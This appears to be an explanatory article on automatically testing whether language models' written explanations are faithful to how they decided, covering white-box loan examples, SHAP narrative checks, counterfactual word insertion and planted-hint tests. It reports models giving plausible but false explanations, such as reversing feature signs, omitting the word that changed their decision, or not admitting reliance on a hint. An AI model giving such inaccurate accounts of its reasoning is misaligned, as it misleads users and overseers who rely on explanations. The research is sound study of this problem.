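# Automated Checking of Natural-Language Explanations Against How a Model Actually Decided

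## The question: does a written explanation match how the model decided?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a reason for almost anything it outputs. When asked why it labelled a news claim false, for example, it writes a few fluent sentences about the evidence. A free-text explanation, also called a natural language explanation, gives the reasons for a decision in ordinary sentences, usually the model's own. People rely on these explanations when deciding whether to trust an answer, but nothing in the way a model produces them guarantees that they describe what it computed. Some explainable AI researchers therefore study whether a computer program can check an explanation against the model's decision process without a human judge.

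Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman's loan application. One explanation reads, "Her debts were too high for her income; her payment record played no part." Another reads, "She missed two payments in the past year; her debts were within the usual limits and played no part." She does have large debts and did miss two payments, so a loan officer might find either explanation plausible. But they contradict each other about how the model decided, so at most one is true. Both could be false, since the model might have refused her because of her postcode.

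The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from an opinion paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separated two qualities that earlier work had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Both loan explanations are plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

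Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes a sound argument for the correct answer from an accurate account of how the model reached it. A model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut and then writes out the textbook reasoning has given a good argument but an unfaithful explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it went wrong.

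Human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation matches how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Raters can only report whether the explanation sounds right, which is plausibility. Comparing the model's explanation with one that a person wrote has the same defect, since the human text records why a person would have refused the loan.

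Measuring whether explanations help people doesn't show whether they match how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model by highlighting parts of its input. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

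### Evaluation without people

An older scheme, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), divides evaluations into three kinds by who does the judging. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task. For example, a researcher measures whether doctors diagnose patients better with the help of explanations. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can do it. A volunteer might pick the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and an input and then predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A program computes a formal measure, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

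Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last kind most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the measure tracked something people needed. The term "functionally-grounded" has since shifted in meaning. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language, uses it for how well an explanation reflects the model, which is close to faithfulness. Human studies can validate a measure of how understandable an explanation is, but if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, they can't validate a measure of faithfulness, which needs some other justification.

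*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete inventory of automatic measures for the evaluation of explainable AI, which it abbreviates as VXAI. It sorts the measures proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups. Most of this work concerns explanations that aren't sentences, especially attributions, which are numbers estimating how much one part of the input or of the model contributed to an output. Twenty-five of the groups apply to attributions over input features. The reviewers found direct support in the literature for applying only two groups to free-text explanations, though they thought another fifteen could be adapted.

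Neither of those two checks does much to show that an explanation is faithful. One tests whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, but a model could pass even if its explanations were consistently wrong about how it decided. The other compares the explanation with a reference text, typically using BLEU or ROUGE, scores that count overlapping words. The text studies that the review lists for this comparison all use human-annotated datasets, and Dembinsky and colleagues regard human annotations as a test of plausibility.

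A more promising candidate among the fifteen uses white-box models, which are simple enough for a person to read their reasons directly, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula. Researchers have used these models to score attributions because the true reasons are available for comparison. Dembinsky and colleagues remark that the same could work for text, where a user can easily check whether the sentences fit the model's known logic. They write that turning this check into an automatic measure "remains challenging but potentially feasible", but they don't propose a method.

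### Two obstacles

Suppose the bank uses a white-box model with this rule: refuse if debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income; otherwise refuse if the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year; otherwise lend. The applicant's repayments come to 45 per cent of her income. Anyone who reads the rule can see that the model refused her at the first step and never reached the step that uses her payment record, so the debt explanation is faithful and the payments explanation isn't. Automating this check is harder, because a program can execute the rule but not an explanation written in ordinary language. If the bank uses a large language model instead, the program also has no readable rule to compare the explanation with.

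Checking an explanation requires a reference standard, meaning whatever the check uses in place of the model's true reasons. Finding one is difficult because nobody writes a language model's rules. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and these are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, where developers can't decipher them. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer (one stage of its processing) and one position in the text while processing an input. A developer running the model can print any activation but can't read a reason directly from the numbers.

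The other obstacle is claim extraction, which means turning the sentences of an explanation into statements that a program can compare with the reference standard. "Her debts were too high for her income; her payment record played no part" is easy to convert because it names two features, gives a direction for one and rules out the other. Real explanations are vaguer. "Her finances looked stretched" might refer to debts, income or missed payments. Omissions are also hard to score. If an explanation never mentions the postcode, the omission may imply that the postcode didn't matter, or the explanation may just be short.

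A common method is to split the text into atomic claims, which each make one assertion, and verify them one at a time. Researchers developed it to score the factual accuracy of long texts, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies it to explanations of a medical model. Splitting helps, but a program still has to interpret each claim, and interpretations differ between programs more than one might expect.

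*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that a faithfulness score can change substantially with the classifier used, even when the model and its explanations stay the same. The classifiers read the reasoning that language models wrote before answering questions that contained a planted hint. They only had to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer. Young measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 for one type of hint and only 0.06 for sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user. On the sycophancy hints, an automated pipeline counted 883 cases as faithful that a judge built on Anthropic's Sonnet model counted as unfaithful, and the reverse happened in 2 cases. The choice of classifier also changed the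 models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

### What can replace a readable model

There are several substitutes for the reference standard, and they vary greatly in strength. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) sorts tests of faithfulness by whether the "ground truth", its term for what an explanation should match, is known, inferred or unknown.

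We can know how a model decided when the model is simple enough to read directly. A linear model computes its output as a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a feature's value and each w is its weight. Feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ, and a faithful attribution should agree with that value. Leiter and colleagues describe this comparison as a sanity check on the explanation method. It is the most reliable reference standard available, but it exists only for readable models, which hardly need explaining.

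Researchers use an inferred ground truth when a model is too complex to read but they have reason to believe it must be using a certain piece of the input. Leiter and colleagues cite an experiment by Poerner and colleagues on a neural network that predicts whether a sentence's verb will be singular or plural from the words before it. The network was right more than 99 per cent of the time, so the researchers concluded that it must be looking at the subject of the sentence, which an ordinary grammar parser can locate. They expected a faithful explanation to give that word the highest score. This is reasonable, but it is still a guess about how the network works based on its accuracy. Artificial datasets designed so that only one feature can justify each answer rest on a similar inference, and Dembinsky and colleagues caution that such datasets don't always have the single valid reason their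 designers intended.

When the ground truth is unknown, researchers can only check whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. If an attribution method ranks certain words as most important, for example, deleting them should sharply lower the model's confidence in its answer. Leiter and colleagues report that this counts as a looser definition of faithfulness. The same idea applies to written explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

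The main advantage of behaviour is that it can be observed for any model that one can run, but it can mislead even in the case of the bank's three-line rule. When the two missed payments are erased from the applicant's file, the model still refuses her, which correctly counts against the explanation that cites them. If the missed payments are restored and her repayments are cut to 30 per cent of income, the model refuses her again, this time at the second step. A program given only these decisions would find that her debts made no difference, and would mark down the one faithful explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that tests that delete features have the same problem, because the output may not change if another feature can produce the same result.

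### Three assumptions beneath the tests

A test that infers a model's reasons from its behaviour has to assume something about how the two are connected. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed existing tests and found three such assumptions, usually unstated. They don't endorse these assumptions, and counterexamples to each are easy to find.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Two programs that decide whether a whole number is even can break this assumption. One looks at the last digit, and the other divides by two and checks for a remainder. They give the same answer for every number but reach it differently. A test that relies on the assumption will fail any explanation method that describes the two programs differently, even though a truthful method should do so. Trained models can differ in this way too. Dembinsky and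 colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration by Anders and colleagues of models with the same outward behaviour and radically different inner workings.

The *prediction assumption* applies the same idea to a single model, which is assumed to make similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose the bank's model refuses two nearly identical applicants. Both have missed two payments, and their repayments are 39 and 41 per cent of income. The model refuses one over the missed payments and the other over debt. Faithful explanations of the two refusals would differ, so a test that expects similar cases to have similar explanations would penalise them. It is also hard to say which inputs to a language model are similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who argue that all three assumptions fail for language models, note that removing a comma can change the output.

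The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Any method that gives each word its own score depends on this assumption. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" occurs in both, and the match between the two occurrences supports the verdict. Separate scores for each word cannot represent that match.

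Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation could meet a strict standard of faithfulness. An explanation approximates the process it describes and always leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They thought collecting such counterexamples would teach the field little. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Under the bank's rule, for example, a method that explains refusals by changing one fact at a time would be right about applicants with a single mark against them but wrong about those with two.

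## Checking sentences against a model whose rules are known

A white-box model's known rules serve as the reference standard for checking an explanation. Extracting the claims to check is still hard, as even a one-line formula can illustrate.

Take a bank that scores loan applicants as follows:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5 × years employed

The inputs are in standardised units, so 0 is the average applicant and +1.0 is one standard deviation above average. A negative score means refusal. One applicant has an income of +1.0, debt of +1.5 and −0.4 for years employed. Her income contributes +2.0 to the score, her debt −4.5 and her years employed −0.2. The total is −2.7, so the model refuses her.

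### Explanations made of numbers

The online version of the VXAI review, from the German AI research centre DFKI, lists the white-box models that researchers have used for such checks. They include linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks with parameters set by hand. The score is usually a measure of similarity or error. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers, ignoring their overall size, and is 1 for a perfect match. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the lists, so a perfect match scores 0.

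For the refused applicant, the correct attribution is (+2.0, −4.5, −0.2). An explanation method that returned (+4.0, −9.0, −0.4) would have a cosine similarity of 1, since the proportions are right, but a mean squared error of 8.1. A method that returned (+2.0, −4.5, +0.2) would do well on both measures, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 and a mean squared error of 0.05, but it would have the wrong sign for employment. A sentence based on it would be false, because it would imply that her time in work had helped her.

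When a model ignores some of the available features, a program can also score an explanation by which features it names. Precision is the share of the named features that the model uses, and recall is the share of the used features that the explanation names. If the bank also recorded postcodes, which the formula ignores, an explanation citing debt and postcode would have a precision of one half and a recall of one third.

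Even with a linear formula, researchers disagree about which attributions are correct. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) notes that some benchmarks use the model's weights, here (2, −3, 0.5), as the correct attribution for every applicant. He objects that weights describe the model in general and not any one decision, and prefers to multiply each weight by the applicant's own value, which gives the contributions above. The two methods give employment opposite signs. Its weight is positive because longer employment raises anyone's score, but its contribution to the refused applicant's score is negative because she has worked for less time than average.

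Riccardo Guidotti's *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021) generated artificial classifiers whose logic is known because it is built in. As Akhavan Rahnama describes the method, one family of classifiers comes from polynomial formulas, which can include terms such as sines and cosines. To produce the answer key for an input, the program finds the nearest point where the decision would change and computes the formula's derivative there, which is how fast the score changes as each feature changes. The loan formula's derivative is the same everywhere, so its key would be the weights. Guidotti also devised keys for explanations written as rules.

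*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) used these classifiers to test two popular attribution methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the decisions around one input. SHAP averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. With 4 features, LIME's attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.42 to the answer key, and SHAP's had 0.30. With 64 features, of which only 16 mattered, the similarities fell to 0.05 and 0.03. For rules, the paper compared the limits each rule sets on a feature with the correct ones. A limit scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0.5 if it is off by one unit.

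These are poor results for classifiers whose logic can be written down, though the answer key may account for part of the gap. For the loan formula, Guidotti's key would contain the weights, while SHAP would return the contributions if it starts from the average applicant. An explanation method can therefore score lower because it measures something slightly different from what the key contains.

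Piaggesi and colleagues had the methods explain the artificial classifiers themselves. Other researchers use a known formula only to generate data, train a neural network on that data, and treat the formula as the correct explanation of the network. Akhavan Rahnama argues that this creates a "blame problem". The network may have learned something other than the formula, such as to ignore employment. An accurate explanation of the network would then not match the formula, and nobody could tell from the score whether the explanation or the network caused the mismatch. Taking the correct answers directly from the model being explained avoids this problem.

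### Three sentences about one refusal

The refused applicant's case gives an idea of what a program would have to settle before it could score sentences in the same way.

Suppose the explanation is "refused for high debt despite good income". A program could extract two claims, that debt counted against her and that income counted for her, and both are correct. "Despite" also implies that debt outweighed income, which it did by 4.5 to 2.0. But the sentence omits employment, which counted slightly against her. A checker that requires every feature with an effect to be mentioned would mark the sentence incomplete, and one that treats an omission as a claim that the feature had no effect would mark it partly false. A more lenient checker could add up the sizes of all the contributions and calculate the share that the sentence covers, which is 6.5 out of 6.7, or 97 per cent. *NEURON* (2026),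 which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports a similar measure, SHAP-mass coverage, of 0.942 for its written explanations.

"Refused for short employment" is harder to judge. The contribution of employment was negative and the model does use that feature, so a checker that looked only at signs and precision would give the sentence full marks. But with an average length of employment, her score would have been −2.5 and the model would still have refused her. Employment alone would have changed the decision only if it had been at least five standard deviations above average. With average debt, her score would have been +1.8. The sentence is true if "for" means "partly because of" and false if it means "mainly because of". To automate the check, someone has to decide how large a contribution must be to count as a reason, because the formula doesn't include a threshold.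 "Short" needs a threshold too, since her value of −0.4 is not far below average.

"Refused as a financial risk" names no feature, so the program may extract no claims to score. It could then fail the sentence for making no claim, pass it for containing no false claim, or leave it out of the average. Leaving it out is risky because a model could improve its average by being vague whenever it was likely to be wrong. Alternatively, the program could take "financial" to cover income and debt together. Their joint contribution is −2.5, so the sentence is true of the pair, although income alone helped her.

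More specific sentences leave less room for interpretation. A program can test "She would have got the loan if her debt had been average" by running the formula again. Few explanations are this easy to test, and even a small change in wording can make the sentence open to interpretation again. With her income and employment unchanged, her debt would have to fall from +1.5 to +0.6 for the bank to lend, so "slightly lower debt would have been enough" is true only if that fall counts as slight.

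An automatic check is still possible, because its designers can fix the rules for judging a sentence in advance and publish them. A faithfulness score means little without those rules, since two checkers given the same formula and the same sentence can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

### Using a language model to extract the claims

Fixed rules can be applied only to information that has been extracted from the explanation, and the most developed attempts to automate this extraction use a language model to read the text. They come from research on narratives, in which a language model turns a table of SHAP values into a few paragraphs for lay readers. The table lists each feature's contribution, so the text can be checked against it.

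Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had one language model write narratives about the decisions of random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests predicted credit risk, students' results and football awards. Another language model, GPT-4o, then read each narrative without seeing the table. For every feature mentioned, it extracted the feature's rank in importance, its sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted probability) and its value, if given. An ordinary program compared these with the table. In the loan example, the correct extraction would be debt first with a negative sign, income second with a positive sign, and employment third with a negative sign.

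To test the extractor, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, so that the text would contain errors. The check flagged all 60. They also ran it on 60 human-written narratives, and it flagged eight, seven of which contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording. That left one false alarm among the 53 narratives they took to be correct.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each narrative covered four features, and a single disagreement in rank or sign was enough to flag it, so the extractor could misread several claims in a shuffled narrative and still flag it. Because the extractor had done so well on the shuffled narratives, the researchers also assumed that the 52 unflagged human narratives were correct.

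Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, checked extractions more directly. They used a Grok model as the extractor because its maker had supplied none of the five models that wrote the narratives. They read 100 narratives themselves and found the extraction fully correct for 94. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one mistake about which features were the top three and one missed probability. Each narrative contained several claims to extract, so the error rate per claim was much lower than 6 per cent.

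These figures are far better than the agreement between classifiers in Young's study, which on some hints was barely above chance. The main reason is probably that the narratives name features from a fixed list, and the prompts require the writer to convey each feature's importance and direction. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a shorter prompt without detailed instructions, measured rank accuracy fell from 82–93 per cent, depending on the model, to 64–80 per cent. They note that such errors can come from false statements or from wording too ambiguous to yield a rank or sign. The extractor's low error rate therefore applies to text written under instructions that make extraction easy. A model explaining itself in its own words might write something harder to extract from, such as "refused as a financial risk".

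Both studies also had to choose a rule for omissions. Their accuracy formula divides the number of correct extractions by the number of features for which the narrative gave something to extract:

accuracy = correct extractions ÷ (features scored − features with nothing to extract)

A value that the narrative never states can't lower the score. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore also count how many of the three most important features each narrative mentions. The share was above 94 per cent for every model, so in this case few errors could have been missed because of omissions.

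The check finds real errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated narratives for people whom a model had turned down for credit, promotion or law school, or had assigned to remedial classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct sign for 98.6 per cent of the features, and GPT-4o-mini for 71 per cent. In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The researchers call the general pattern a "plausible falsehood". In data on Saudi employees, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Other models generated narratives in which students who had never failed a class had faced challenges in the past.

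Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had produced the same effect on purpose. They reversed every sign in the table, which led to nonsense such as goals lowering a team's chance of an award, and then asked the language model for a narrative as usual. Between 15 and 31 per cent of the signs in the narrative matched the original table instead of the reversed one. The model had apparently replaced implausible entries with plausible ones, and a reader without the table would probably have preferred the altered version.

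Some claims in a narrative can't be checked against the table. A sentence may explain that many fouls lower a team's chances "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football", and SHAP values can't confirm or refute that reason. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extracted such assumptions and measured their perplexity, which is higher the less probable a language model finds a piece of text. When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to be less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it didn't rise reliably in the narratives with reversed signs, and it fell for two of the four models that wrote them. Perplexity also measures only how plausible an assumption is.

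Later work uses the extracted errors to revise the text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program reports which features have the wrong rank, sign or value, and another looks up the correct entries and tells the writer how to revise. This loop can fix only the kinds of error the extractor looks for. It would also make the text agree with the SHAP table, which may itself misrepresent the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure faithfulness to the model only if the table is faithful. For a random forest, the table's faithfulness has to be established separately.

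### Turning an explanation into logic

An alternative is to translate the explanation into a formal statement and work out what follows from it. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, did this for natural language inference, a task in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is the neutral case. The explanations in this task usually relate two phrases, A and B, and three patterns cover them:

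| The model's decision | Form of the explanation | Expected decision after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | Entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | Entailment for one rewrite, neutral for another |

In one example, the premise is a photograph and the hypothesis is "There are people playing the piano". The model predicts that the photograph contradicts the hypothesis, and the explanation is that the people are playing woodwind instruments and not the piano. The program replaces "the piano" with "woodwind instruments" to produce the counterfactual input "There are people playing woodwind instruments". If the explanation is right, the model should now predict "entailment". Ordinary logic has no equivalent of the neutral answer, so the method uses first-order free logic, which allows statements that are neither true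 nor false. The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the expected answer.

Unlike the loan formula, the model here is a neural network that nobody can read. The logic gives the expected answer, but the reference standard is the model's behaviour.

Extraction was again the difficult part. Naive substitution turns "the boy is outside" and "a tire swing is usually installed outside" into "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues compared fixed text patterns with GPT-Neo, a small language model given 20 handwritten examples for each type of decision. They scored the rewritten hypotheses with METEOR, which measures word overlap with human rewrites on a scale from 0 to 1. On explanations written by people, GPT-Neo scored between 0.74 and 0.82. The fixed patterns reached 0.69 on contradictions but only 0.01 on neutral cases, where the phrasing varies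 more.

To test the whole procedure, the researchers asked people to label counterfactual hypotheses that other people had written. They then checked whether the automatic score was higher when the model agreed with the human label than when it didn't. The results ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the type of decision and the distance measure, where 0.5 means no separation between the two groups and 1 means perfect separation. These results were modest, though mostly better than those of two earlier measures. The researchers had also first removed every case in which most annotators disagreed with the answer the logic predicted. Without this filter the results were negative, which Sia and colleagues attribute to poor human explanations. They cite an earlier finding that only about 60 per cent of the explanations in the underlying text dataset were logically valid.

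The method works only when an explanation relates two phrases and that relation is enough to justify the answer. "Refused for high debt despite good income" doesn't qualify because it weighs one factor against another. Even when an explanation does qualify, passing the check is weak evidence that it describes how the model decided. Another of the paper's examples explains a decision about a barking dog by saying that a dog is an animal. A competent model will accept "animal" in place of "dog" whether or not it used that relation to reach its original answer.

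### From small models to large ones

Akhavan Rahnama considers white-box checks the most principled way to test attributions, but cautions that explanation methods are meant for black boxes, and a method that is accurate on logistic regression may still fail on a more complex model. The sharp decline that Piaggesi and colleagues measured between 4 and 64 features suggests that even modest growth in a model can make a difference. Failure on a white-box model is more informative than success, because a method that can't recover three contributions from the loan formula gives little reason to trust it with a neural network.

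In the narrative studies, a random forest made the decision and a language model described it from a table of evidence. A language model has no such table when it explains its own decision, so its ability to summarise one accurately doesn't show that it can report its own reasons.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified rows of financial data and stated whether each feature had pushed the answer up or down. In some cases a model called a feature's influence positive when its SHAP values showed a strongly negative one. Asking for a rationale as well helped only a little, raising average agreement for Gemma-2-9B from 50.0 to 57.2 per cent. The study suggests that the models' statements followed the everyday associations of the feature names more than the patterns in the data. Unlike known rules, SHAP values only estimate what drove a large model's answer,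 so some of the disagreement may come from the estimate.

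## Adding a word or a hint to the input and looking for it in the explanation

A tester can avoid relying on such estimates by adding one word to a model's input and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model's decision changes, the word must have made a difference, and a program can search for it in the explanation the model gives for the new decision. This test needs no readable rules, and it reduces claim extraction to searching for a known word.

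Suppose the bank uses a large language model to read application letters. The model approves a letter asking for "a loan for my shop" but refuses the same letter when the word "seasonal" is added before "shop". Its explanation for the refusal is that the applicant's debts are too high. A loan officer might agree, but the debts are the same in both letters.

### The counterfactual test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the counterfactual test. A program records the model's decision on an input, then tries inserting different words or short phrases in different places until the decision changes. If the model's explanation of the new decision contains none of the inserted words, the program counts it as unfaithful.

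In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", which is right because the premise doesn't give his height. When the program changes the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer becomes "contradiction". That is also right, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

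Atanasova and colleagues trained four versions of T5-base, a small language model, on human-written explanations and tested them on three datasets. The e-SNLI dataset has the same kind of premise-and-hypothesis task that Sia and colleagues studied. CoS-E has common-sense questions with three possible answers, and in ComVE the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. Some insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and others came from a second T5 model trained to suggest words that fit a different answer. The table gives the combined results, with ranges across the four versions.

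| Dataset | Cases where an insertion changed the decision | Share of those whose explanation left it out | Unfaithful explanations as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These figures come from a small model imitating human explanations, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. The last column also depends on how many insertions the program tries. It tried four words at each of four positions, and Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more could find more unfaithful explanations from the same model. The choice of words also affects the results. On e-SNLI, explanations left out the random words more often than the suggested ones, perhaps because the random words were rarer.

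An inserted word can also change a decision indirectly. "Seasonal" might have led the bank's model to give more weight to the applicant's debts, in which case "her debts are too high" would be partly true. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but assume it is rare, and they argue that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway. Searching for exact words could also miss a paraphrase, such as "a business that closes in winter". One of the researchers read 800 cases and found no paraphrases, but T5's explanations were short, and a chatbot's might well contain some.

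Passing the test proves less than failing it. The program checks only the explanation for the edited input, so even if the bank's model had mentioned the seasonal shop, we wouldn't know whether it faithfully explains its decisions on unedited letters.

The same paper also describes the input reconstruction test, which checks whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the decision. A program builds a new input from those reasons alone and runs the model on it. For e-SNLI, the program relies on stock phrases, much like Sia and colleagues' fixed patterns. For example, it turns "X is the same as Y" into a new input with X as the premise and Y as the hypothesis. If the explanation was faithful, the model should give the same answer as before.

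In one case, the premise was that people were talking outside a building, and the hypothesis was that they were having a chat before going in to work. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program then gave it only "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The model answered "entailment", so the reason it gave couldn't have been enough for the original answer. The real reason may have been that the premise doesn't mention work.

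The program could rebuild between 39 and 45 per cent of the e-SNLI inputs. It found unfaithful explanations in 8 to 10 per cent of all cases, or about a fifth of those it could rebuild. For ComVE, it could always rebuild the input by replacing the sensible sentence with the explanation, and 23 to 40 per cent of explanations failed. The researchers found no way to rebuild inputs for CoS-E.

### Why talkative explanations pass

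A model can always pass the counterfactual test by copying out its entire input as its explanation, because the copy will include the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and argued that a useful explanation must also leave out words that made no difference. Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) therefore includes insertions that had little effect. It measures the correlation between how much each insertion changed the model's predicted probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it.

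The total variation distance measures how far an insertion shifts the model's probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers. If an insertion raises the probability of refusal from 49 to 51 per cent, the distance is 0.02. If it raises the probability from 1 to 49 per cent, the distance is 0.48. The original test would count only the smaller shift, because only that shift changes the decision.

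Developers of commercial models don't always reveal these probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a simpler score, Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. In the paper's experiments, Phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9 per cent.

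Take 100 insertions, of which 20 change the decision, and a model that is fairly selective about what it mentions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 15 | 5 |
| Didn't change it | 20 | 60 |

The model leaves out 5 of the 20 insertions that mattered, so it fails the counterfactual test 25 per cent of the time. To get the correlation, multiply the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

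(15 × 60 − 5 × 20) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) ≈ 0.42

Now take a talkative model that mentions all 20 insertions that mattered and 76 of the 80 that didn't. Its failure rate is 0 per cent, but its correlation is much lower:

(20 × 4 − 0 × 76) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 96 × 4) ≈ 0.10

The model that mentions nearly every word gets a perfect score on the counterfactual test, although a reader learns almost nothing from any one mention.

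Siegel and colleagues had found the same pattern in real models in 2024. They tested the Llama 2 family, using ECQA in place of CoS-E. ECQA has common-sense questions with five options and longer human explanations, which the models imitated. These are the results for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Failure rate on the counterfactual test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
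| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful by failure rate but have the lowest correlation, because they repeated large parts of the question and so mentioned most insertions, whether or not those insertions had mattered.

But correlation can overrate terse explanations. In the example with 100 insertions, a model that mentioned only 5 of the 20 words that mattered and none of the others would have a correlation of 0.46. This is higher than the selective model's, even though the explanations leave out three quarters of the words that changed the decision. In the 2025 experiments, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters seemed more faithful when the researchers asked it to be concise.

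The score also depends on how often insertions change the model's decision. The selective model mentions 75 per cent of the words that changed its decision and 25 per cent of the rest. At those rates, its correlation would be 0.50 if half of all insertions changed its decision, but 0.13 if only 1.4 per cent did, as happened with the Qwen model on ComVE. So two models' Phi-CCT scores aren't directly comparable unless insertions change their decisions about equally often.

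Siegel and colleagues proposed another score, F-AUROC, to deal with both problems. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they plot the share of influential words the explanations mention against the share of uninfluential ones, and they measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 means mentions match influence perfectly. If the terse, selective and talkative explanations above all came from one model, its area would be about 0.79.

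The 2025 study covered 75 models from 13 families. On every score, models that were better at the tasks were also more faithful, and within each family the larger models did better. But these were ordinary common-sense tasks, and Siegel and colleagues caution that on such questions an accurate model probably has little conflict between plausible and faithful explanations. The trend might not hold for a model whose real reasons people would object to.

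### Planting a hint

Other researchers insert a hint about the answer, as Miles Turpin and colleagues did in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues did in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The 2025 paper tested models that write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The tester gives the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to the hinted option, another language model reads the reasoning and decides whether the first model acknowledged relying on the hint.

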